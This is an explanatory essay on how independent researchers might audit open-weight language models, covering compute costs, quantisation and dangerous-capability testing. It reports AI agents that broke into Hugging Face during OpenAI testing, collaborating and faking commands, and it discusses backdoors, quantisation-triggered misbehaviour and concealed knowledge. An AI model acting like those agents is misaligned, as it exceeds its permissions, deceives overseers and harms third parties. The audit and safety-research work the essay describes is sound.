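# Can distributed independent researchers audit open-weight AI models?

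## Open weights, outside audits and citizen science

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The best-known examples are language models, which produce text and code in response to written instructions. Their developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Outsiders can test these models without asking the developer's permission, and government institutes and university groups already do. It is less clear whether a loose community of independent researchers (people whom the developer has not employed, selected or given special access) can do the same with modest hardware, and whether others should believe their findings. The evidence comes partly from recent audits of AI models and partly from citizen science, in which volunteers have done serious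 research over the internet for about thirty years.

### What comes with the download

Weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training adjusts them repeatedly against examples, and their final values largely determine how the model answers a given input. A model can have a great many weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

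Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine or a rented one, give it any instructions they like, and keep the exact version they tested. They can read its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. They can also alter the model, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. And they can leave out the filters that commercial services use to block harmful requests, because those filters are separate programs. A customer of a closed model has much less access. They send text to the company's servers and get text back, and some companies also let them fine-tune a model that stays on those servers.

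People often call downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong. Meta's Llama models, for instance, carry restrictive licences and come with the code for running the model but not the code for training it. A fully open release adds the training code and the training data. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), by Ai2, a non-profit laboratory that publishes fully open models under the name Olmo, gives an example of how researchers can use this extra material. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. With only the weights, they could have measured the scores but not found the copies. Ai2 has an interest in making this point, but it seems sound, because researchers cannot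 search data they do not have. Most publicly released models come without their training data, so outside auditors have to infer how a model was trained from the finished model.

### What auditors look for

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines an audit as a formal review of whether a system or organisation conforms to set standards. AI researchers often use the word more loosely, for a structured test of a model against a stated question, with methods and results that others can examine. The looser sense suits open-weight models better because there is still no consensus on how developers should manage the risks of these models, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Even the looser sense excludes chatting with a model for an evening and posting an alarming screenshot.

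Many audits test for dangerous capabilities, such as assisting in weapons development or carrying out cyberattacks. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Yet Axios reported that Kimi K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general ranking of text models by the evaluator Arena. A model's overall ranking can therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous it is in a particular field.

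A hidden behaviour is something a model does only in circumstances that ordinary tests do not reproduce. It may be an accident of training, or someone may have planted it to appear when a particular trigger is present, in which case it is a backdoor. For example, a model might write sound code until a certain company's name appears in its instructions. A clean result is less informative in a search for a backdoor than in a test for a dangerous capability, because the auditor knows which capability to ask for but may have no idea what the trigger is.

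Clean results are also hard to interpret in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester made too little effort. Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, longer running time or further training. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a demanding version, published in August 2025, the same month the company released its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with hacking exercises, and then compared the result with other models. The exercise makes sense because anyone can do the same after release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a paper on a fully open multilingual model, makes the related argument that further training can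 remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, so testers have to measure what the model could contribute to harm regardless of whether it currently refuses.

How far an auditor can go also depends on access. Black-box access shows only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows the weights and internal activations. "Grey-box" covers the partial views in between, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Input-output testing cannot measure what a modified model would do, and UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends full-access audits before release for that reason. An open-weight release gives white-box access to everybody, although how much it helps varies with the task, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

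### Why the developer's own tests are not enough

Some strong open-weight models are released with little or no published safety testing. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. In risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and external testing, the panel gave an F to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, all of which publish open weights. No company scored above C+. The grades are based on public documents and a survey that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return, so an F may partly reflect a lack of disclosure.

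A count of what developers disclose has the same limit. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, one per organisation. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with the model. The researchers stress that a developer may have run a test without mentioning it. That caveat is fair, but a hospital or software firm choosing a model now still can't see the results of unreported tests.

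Developers' release practices vary and are changing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safety testing and staged releases for the company's Inkling models. The Apertus developers put each release candidate through a manual review that can block publication, and give independent third parties early access. DeepSeek, one of the companies with an F, published a policy in December 2026 that sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks. Models below the strongest open-weight reference can be released. Those that match or exceed it need further analysis and approval. In the top tier, DeepSeek will not publish weights without documented evidence of a safety margin. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy also requires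 tests without the safeguards of DeepSeek's own service, since people who download a model will run it that way. The policy is a real improvement, but DeepSeek set the red lines itself, and outsiders should want to check a company's account of its own product, as researchers have already tried to do for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5.

Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to undo. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can slow a model's spread by taking it down, but nobody can delete the copies already on other people's disks. Businesses that have built products on the model inherit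 its flaws, and a corrected version helps only those who install it. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision.

Audits matter more as open-weight models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the best closed models, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. There is a separate dispute over whether developers should release the weights of the strongest models at all.

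### Scrutiny by invitation

Closed models also get outside scrutiny, but on the developer's terms. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, the website that hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on a hacking benchmark. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, trying to understand what the agents had done. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and cite it as an example of how little authority outside auditors have.

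The investigators set out their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of the three worked there, and the third came from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
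- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a high-level description of the scope and terms.

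The inquiry still produced findings that no outsider could have learned from the weights, because they concern what happened on particular days inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and the investigators spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits analysing them. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that around 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had faked. The investigators say that, apart from what they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

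Even so, the investigators depended on OpenAI throughout. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they got a much fuller set only with the third invitation. METR says the investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone next time. This affected some judgement calls in the drafting, they say, though they stand by their conclusions.

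The *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came out on 10 August, two weeks after Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. Agarwal could test the official weights on another company's servers with no filter in front of them, and anyone who doubts the findings can get the same weights and repeat the tests. Agarwal could not see how Moonshot had trained the model or how Moonshot's customers were using it.

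Goyal and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from a few evaluators embedded in a company, who have deep access, to many outside auditors, who have more independence but less access. Open weights remove much of this trade-off for the model itself, but auditors still have other needs, including computing power, which a model with trillions of parameters requires in large amounts.

### Three kinds of citizen science

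Many people with small resources can sometimes make up for the lack of a well-equipped laboratory. In citizen science, volunteers outside the profession contribute in one of three ways.

- **Lent computing time.** SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of other civilisations, and GIMPS, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, uses them to look for very large prime numbers.
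- **Volunteer classification.** Galaxy Zoo asked members of the public to sort photographs of galaxies by shape.
- **Collaborative problem solving.** Foldit turned the folding of proteins into a competitive puzzle game, and in the Polymath projects mathematicians, amateurs among them, worked on open problems together in blog comments.

Auditing a language model involves all three kinds of work. People have to run the model thousands of times, read and label its outputs, and think of prompts that nobody else has tried. The comparison is loose in one respect, because two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, whereas a computer can settle whether a number is prime.

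### When scrutiny is meaningful

Many people can examine a model without making anyone safer. To be meaningful, scrutiny should detect real problems, produce results others can rely on, and arrive in time to matter, and someone should be able to act on it.

Auditors should find the serious flaws in a model without repeatedly reporting false ones. Bengio and colleagues expect that a wider pool of testers is more likely to find harmful flaws, but they say this is not guaranteed.

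Reliance is about whether readers can depend on an audit when they have no reason to trust the auditor. OpenAI allowed the Hugging Face investigators to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, but the investigators' professional reputations gave readers a reason to trust them. An unknown volunteer has no such reputation, so strangers must be able to check the volunteer's result.

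Whether an audit is done in time depends on the decision it is meant to inform. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the target date for releasing the weights, when Moonshot could in principle still have withheld them. Volunteers who must wait for the download are too late to influence the release, but they can still be early enough to help a company choosing a model to build on or a developer preparing the next version.

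Open weights do worst on the last test. If an auditor finds a fault in a closed model, the developer can withdraw the model for every user the same day. With an open-weight model, the possible responses are weaker and are split among many people. The developer can correct the next release, a hosting site can remove the files, businesses can switch to another model, and network defenders can prepare for what attackers will now be able to do. A finding needs to reach whichever of them can act on it, in a form they can use.

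## Running the model: memory, speed and money

Running a downloaded model, reading its activations and fine-tuning it require different amounts of memory, and a machine that can run a model may have far too little to fine-tune it. Disk space is rarely the obstacle, but the weights also have to fit in fast memory, usually that of a graphics card (GPU), because the machine reads them again to produce each token (a word or piece of a word).

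### Counting the bytes

The starting point is a short formula:

weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits each, a common format for releases. That is more than any gaming card holds. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer card and leaves about 10 GB for working memory. Much of that working memory holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and these take up more space as the conversation gets longer.

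Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its main weights use the MXFP4 format, which stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. At that rate the model takes up about 1.5 TB, so the weights alone would fill about 62 cards of 24 GB. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports a slightly larger measured size of 1.56 TB for the downloaded files, which raises the count to about 65 cards.

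A working system needs much more memory. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, data-centre cards with 80 GB each, and about 2.4 TB of their memory was in use once the server was ready. That included working memory the software had reserved in advance, but the server's log still shows room for only about 140,000 tokens of stored text. The server advertised the model's full context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of a million tokens. Anyone testing how the model behaves in very long conversations would have run out of room well before that limit.

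An auditor also can't add cards one at a time. The usual method gives every card an equal slice of each layer, so the number of cards must divide evenly into both Kimi K3's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168. The largest such number is 32. Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory, but 32 do, and a 40-card cluster would leave eight cards unused. Newer cards have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s, eight AMD MI355Xs, or at least sixteen Nvidia B200s.

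### Reading activations and changing weights

Saving activations takes little memory compared with the weights. Kimi K3 has 93 layers with a width of 7,168, according to Moonshot AI's model card, so one set of 16-bit activations per layer takes about 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a 1,000-token answer. Software is the bigger difficulty. Fast serving programs are fast partly because they don't write out intermediate values, and vLLM merged several steps of Kimi K3's attention layers into one operation for this reason. Researchers who study a model's internals often use slower, more transparent code. They also often keep the weights at their original 16 bits, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs an 80 GB card instead of a 24 GB one.

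Fine-tuning every weight takes much more memory. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which training should adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A large matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million numbers. Two matrices of rank 16 contain 2 × 5,000 × 16 = 160,000, less than 1% as many, and only these need the extra memory for training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to look for hidden behaviours in open-weight models of 27 to 35 billion parameters, in one case with 450 training examples. If the frozen weights are stored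 at 4 bits, a small training job on a 27-billion-parameter model can just fit on a 24 GB card. But LoRA does not shrink the frozen model, so it does not make Kimi K3 any easier to fit on a home computer.

| Task | 27-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run at about 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Read activations | 54 GB at 16 bits, plus what the auditor saves | 1.5 TB, plus 1.3 GB per 1,000 tokens saved |
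| Fine-tune with LoRA | 13.5 GB (4 bits) or 54 GB (16 bits), plus working memory | 1.5 TB, plus working memory |
| Fine-tune every weight | About 430 GB | About 45 TB |

### How fast the text comes out

For a single user, a GPU spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them. This puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, can read about 1,000 GB per second from its memory. If it has to read all 13.5 GB of a 27-billion-parameter model for every token, it can generate at most about 74 tokens per second, faster than most people read.

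Most of the largest models do not use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters. Its router picks two of eight experts in each layer, so each token uses only about 13 billion. The model runs at roughly the speed of a 13-billion-parameter model but needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one, because the next token may use any of the experts.

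Kimi K3 goes much further, using only 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion parameters for each token. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the cards read about 55 GB per token instead of 1.5 TB, or somewhat more because some parts of the model are not in the 4-bit format. AMD lists the MI355X's memory bandwidth as 8 TB per second, so eight cards can generate at most roughly 1,160 tokens per second.

Real systems fall far short of that. Hyperstack quotes vLLM's results for Nvidia's GB300, which has similar bandwidth. A single user got 111 tokens per second on eight cards and 118 on sixteen. Doubling the number of cards doubled the total bandwidth but raised the speed by only 6%. The cards have to exchange results at every layer, and adding more doesn't shorten that step.

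Hyperstack's own 32 H100s, in four machines connected by ordinary Ethernet, generated 5.8 tokens per second. The network was one cause of the low speed. The company also lists its older cards, which cannot multiply 4-bit weights directly, and its decision to omit some standard accelerations. It did not test these causes separately, so the result does not show how much the network alone reduced the speed.

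The Hugging Face user post *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes a cheaper setup that keeps Kimi K3 in the ordinary memory of an old two-processor server, with a GPU to help. The server's 16 memory channels can read at most about 400 GB per second, which by the same arithmetic limits it to around 7 tokens per second. That would be painfully slow for conversation but tolerable for overnight tests. The auditor would still need to find a server with nearly 2 TB of memory.

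### Why a model does not divide like a telescope recording

SETI@home cut its recordings into work units that one home computer could analyse alone, so a machine that was slow or went offline didn't hold up the others. A group of volunteers could pool their graphics cards to hold a model too large for any one of them, but their machines would then depend on one another constantly. Each machine would hold part of the model, and every token would have to pass through all of them in order before work on the next token could start.

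Suppose that Kimi K3 is split across 62 homes and each handover between them takes 50 milliseconds. Each token then takes 62 × 0.05 = 3.1 seconds. When Hyperstack asked Kimi K3 to say in one sentence who it was, the model produced 135 tokens, 109 of them reasoning. The same response would take the 62 homes about seven minutes. Faster broadband would not help much, since the delay comes from distance and the equipment along the way, and the activations for one token at one layer are only about 14 kB.

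Sixty-two is also optimistic, because Kimi K3's 93 layers average about 17 GB each and a 24 GB card can hold only one whole layer. Keeping the layers whole would take about 93 cards and 4.7 seconds per token. Splitting each layer across all the cards, as data centres do, would be slower. A simple version needs two exchanges per layer, according to vLLM, and 186 exchanges at 50 milliseconds each take more than nine seconds.

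With only one conversation under way, 61 of the 62 machines are idle at any moment. Batching, which means processing many prompts together, recovers much of this wasted capacity. If the volunteers start 62 conversations at staggered times, the chain produces a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second in total. Each machine can also process several prompts in one pass, because it can read its weights once and apply them to all the prompts. But each conversation still waits at least 3.1 seconds for its next token.

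In Hyperstack's test, batching four simultaneous requests raised total output from 5.8 to 14 tokens per second but slowed each request to 3.5. The total probably didn't quadruple partly because different prompts use different experts, so the cards have more weights to read. Batching suits an audit that sends ten thousand short questions and collects the answers the next day. It doesn't speed up a long agent test, because the model has to see the result of one action before choosing the next.

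Speculative decoding shortens the wait. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the predictions in one pass. With the small model that accompanied vLLM's Kimi K3 release, each pass yielded about 4.7 accepted tokens on coding and 2.6 on creative writing. Across 62 homes, that would cut the wait to between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds per token, ignoring the time the small model takes. That is still very slow for a model that may reason for thousands of tokens before it answers.

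Volunteers have tried running models this way with Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022. It let each person serve a few layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and generated about one token per second on consumer graphics cards. A 2023 version, which also ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, was up to ten times faster than offloading, in which a single machine keeps swapping weights in from slower memory. Petals also gave users the activations, which allowed some white-box work. It showed that the idea works, but BLOOM is about a sixteenth the size of Kimi K3.

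Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project of 2025 went back to independent work units. Contributors helped train a model with 32 billion parameters by running complete copies of it and sending back finished answers. Volunteers auditing a model can do the same if each can run the whole model, and dividing the prompts among them is far easier than dividing the model.

### What fits on a home card

How much a volunteer network can do at home therefore depends on how good small models are. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best models that fit on one top gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is now more than a year old. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. In May it found that the best open-weight models of any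 size had trailed closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026.

Small models have kept improving since then. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, easily the most capable model for a consumer machine. It scored 52 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. Kimi K3, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, scored 60, and Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 47. A volunteer with one graphics card can now audit a capable model, and the audit is useful in itself because many other people can run the same model at home.

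Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a model's short stories whether it was concealing what it knew about an unrelated subject. When the concealment came from instructions in the prompt, the classifiers sometimes worked on models with around 8 billion parameters, but did no better than chance on models above 70 billion. A method that works on a model small enough to run at home therefore still has to be tested on the larger models that worry people most, where it may fail.

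"Modest hardware" has also become expensive. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the price of an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, at under $2,500. By September 2026, some were selling for as much as $9,000 (Amir, 2026, *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*). Graphics card prices rose 35% in the three months to November, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Second-hand prices have also risen. The RX 7900 XTX, a 24 GB card from AMD, went up 27% in six weeks on eBay (Murtaza, 2026, *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*).

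Auditors who care more about memory than speed have had cheaper choices. In July, four of Intel's Arc Pro B70 cards cost less than $3,800 (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPUs are so expensive*). Their combined 128 GB of memory is enough to hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and read its activations. But the lowest price of one card rose from $949 at its launch in March to about $1,300 by late August (Popular AI, 2026, *Arc Pro B70 prices jumped*), so four would cost about $5,200. Much research software also works best on Nvidia's cards.

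### Renting, borrowing and using somebody else's copy

Renting GPUs is usually cheaper than buying them for occasional work. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median prices from public listings in early November 2026.

| Card | Memory | Median price per hour | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $0.48 | Running a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.72 | The same, with longer conversations or light LoRA training |
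| A100 | 40 or 80 GB | $1.94 | Reading that model's activations at 16 bits (80 GB version) |
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.92 | The same, faster |
| B200 | About 180 GB | $7.99 | Kimi K3, with sixteen cards |
| B300 | 288 GB | $9.32 | Kimi K3, with eight cards |

At $0.72 an hour, an auditor could rent an RTX 5090 continuously for more than nine months for $5,000. Running Kimi K3 on eight B300s would cost about $75 an hour, but the auditor might not find them, since Sarı could confirm that only 10% of B300 listings were available. For recent cards, spot rentals, which the owner can reclaim at any time, cost a little over half as much as ordinary ones.

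An auditor who rents a machine chooses the model files, the precision and the software, so almost nothing about the model is hidden. But the auditor also has to set everything up correctly. Kimi K3, for example, is meant to receive its earlier reasoning back at each turn of a conversation, and Moonshot warns that its answers may become unstable otherwise. Hyperstack points out that many standard client programs silently drop that reasoning, so a careless auditor could end up testing the model in a degraded state.

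Mistakes are expensive on a large cluster. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s at spot prices. Setting them up took 52 minutes and cost $55 before the first prompt. At 14 tokens per second, a million tokens would take about 20 hours and cost nearly $1,300. Better hardware and larger batches would greatly reduce both the time and the cost.

Hosted copies are far cheaper for ordinary prompting. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each, including reasoning, would cost about $150 plus the cost of the input. The cloud company has paid for the hardware and keeps it busy by serving many customers at once, which a lone auditor can't do.

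An auditor who uses a hosting service mainly gives up certainty about which model is answering. Hosts can change the precision, shorten the context window, filter requests or update the software without notice. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists an 8-bit copy with a context window of 32,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of the original's. Some services also pass requests on to other companies. In *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on computational biology, the answers attributed to the open-weight model GLM 5.2 came from five hosts. If one of them had set up the model badly, readers could not tell from the combined score.

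Even rerunning the exact version of a model is less certain with a hosted copy. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) counts this ability as an advantage of open weights, but the study used its open-weight model, K-EXAONE, through a hosted service, where the advantage lasts only as long as the host keeps the same copy. Hosted and downloadable versions can also differ from the start. Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and up to a million tokens, while the released weights handle only text and do not support the full million, so an audit of one version would not fully cover the other.

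Fine-tuning services train a model on the provider's machines and usually charge by the amount of text processed. Kane and colleagues name two, OpenAI's service and Thinking Machines' Tinker. An auditor who uses such a service doesn't need hardware with enough memory to train the model, but doesn't see the training happen. The service may also lack the controls the auditor needs. For example, Kane and colleagues' method updates only a random fraction of the LoRA parameters, and they say existing services would need modification to support it.

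Shared research facilities come closest to giving a small team white-box access to a large model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps open-weight models loaded on shared machines. Researchers send it short programs that read or alter a model's activations. Many researchers can use the same copy of a model, so they don't have to rent a cluster. But they depend on the facility to host the model they want and to keep it there long enough for others to repeat the work.

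ACCESS, which the foundation also supports, grants free time on university computers. Ashok and colleagues used it to run their concealment experiments on Jetstream2, a system at Indiana University. Researchers with such a grant install the model themselves, so little is hidden from them. But ACCESS mainly serves people at American institutions, which makes it less useful to the independent researchers who most need free computing.

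### What quantisation does to a test

A home auditor who runs a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is testing a slightly altered version of the model that the developer released. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the quantising software chooses a scale for each small block of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

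Most of the rounding errors in a good 4-bit copy cancel out, so it often scores nearly as well as the original on benchmarks. Individual answers can still change. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a small error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from the different token. This may barely change an average over a thousand questions, but it matters more in a search for one rare answer, which may appear in only one of the two versions.

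The effects of quantisation can also be systematic. Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. The training had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of the change. A developer could therefore test the 16-bit release and wrongly conclude that dangerous knowledge is also gone from the quantised copies people run at home.

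Somebody could exploit the same gap on purpose. Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved well at full precision but wrote insecure code or otherwise misbehaved once a user quantised them. An auditor who rented a large card to test the original weights would have missed the problem, while a volunteer running the quantised version on a cheap card could have found it.

Kimi K3 is different because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards and released it in that form. An auditor who runs it at 4 bits is therefore testing the released model. Compressing the weights further, for example to 2 bits, would shrink them to about 700 GB, but the auditor would then be testing an altered model.

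Which version to test depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Volunteers can search cheaply at 4 bits, then repeat any test that gives an alarming result at 16 bits on a rented H100, which costs a few dollars an hour for a model of this size. If the behaviour appears only at 4 bits, it is still a problem for people who run that version, but the auditor should not attribute it to the original release. Finding no problem at one precision does not rule it out at the other.

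## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests are meant to show whether a model would help someone do severe harm that they could not have done without it. Testing this directly would mean carrying out an attack, so testers choose a type of attacker, give the model tasks that such an attacker would have to complete, try to get its best performance, score the results and compare them with a baseline. A different choice at any of these steps can change the conclusion.

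### The steps of an evaluation

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is a useful example because the company described each step. OpenAI started with a threat model, a description of the attacker's aims, skills and resources. It assumed a technically skilled group that could collect specialist training data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

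Tse and colleagues argue that assessors should judge every open-weight model against a well-resourced attacker of this sort. They think an open-weight model crosses a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one because attackers can improve it after release. That seems right about the worst case, but it doesn't show how many people could cause it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Volunteers who test what an amateur could do with a gaming card are answering a different question from OpenAI's, and they need to say so.

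The tasks stand in for parts of a real attack. For biology, OpenAI's tests included a new one called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote down unpublished laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The model had to work out the mistake. The final version has 52 procedures with three questions each. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used five small simulated networks and capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles where finding a hidden piece of text (the flag) proves success. Most of the biology questions are harmless in themselves, which makes them safer to use, but a high score doesn't prove that the model could help with a real attack.

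To elicit gpt-oss's capabilities, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it with web access and removed its refusals. They also had many copies of the model vote on an answer, but this didn't raise the biology scores. To prevent cheating on the hacking exercises, they blocked websites that contained the solutions.

A program can score a hacking exercise because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. Free-text answers are harder to score. For some of the biology tests, OpenAI used an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and for one of those tests it supplied detailed marking guides.

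The last step is to compare the model's scores with a baseline. Twelve scientists with doctorates answered one question on each TroubleshootingBench procedure, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score as the baseline for expert ability. It also compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It included the other open-weight models to estimate how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

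In biology, fine-tuning raised the model's scores considerably, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could look things up. It scored a point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others, and it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it did no better than o3 on any test, and none of the models got through a simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, that is the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

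OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so their worst case may be worse than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss may have added even less than it seemed to. The study could also have missed real ability because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the hacking exercises included no undiscovered flaws in real software. OpenAI also warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could still take open-weight models to a dangerous level. The models tested date from 2025, so the study is now more useful as a method than as a guide to current risk.

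### Quizzes, agent tasks and trials with people

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides tests for misuse into automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Automated tests range from multiple-choice quizzes to long tasks for agents, and their costs vary widely.

The cheapest test is a knowledge quiz such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If Kimi K3 wrote 1,000 tokens for each answer, the whole quiz would cost about $60 at Moonshot's prices, plus a little for the input. A small model could take the quiz on a home graphics card for the price of the electricity. The Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 questions written by virologists with doctorates, is closer to practical work because it covers the know-how needed to run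 virology experiments in a laboratory.

Even a hard quiz measures only what a model can tell people. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. This does not show that a novice with such a model can do the laboratory work.

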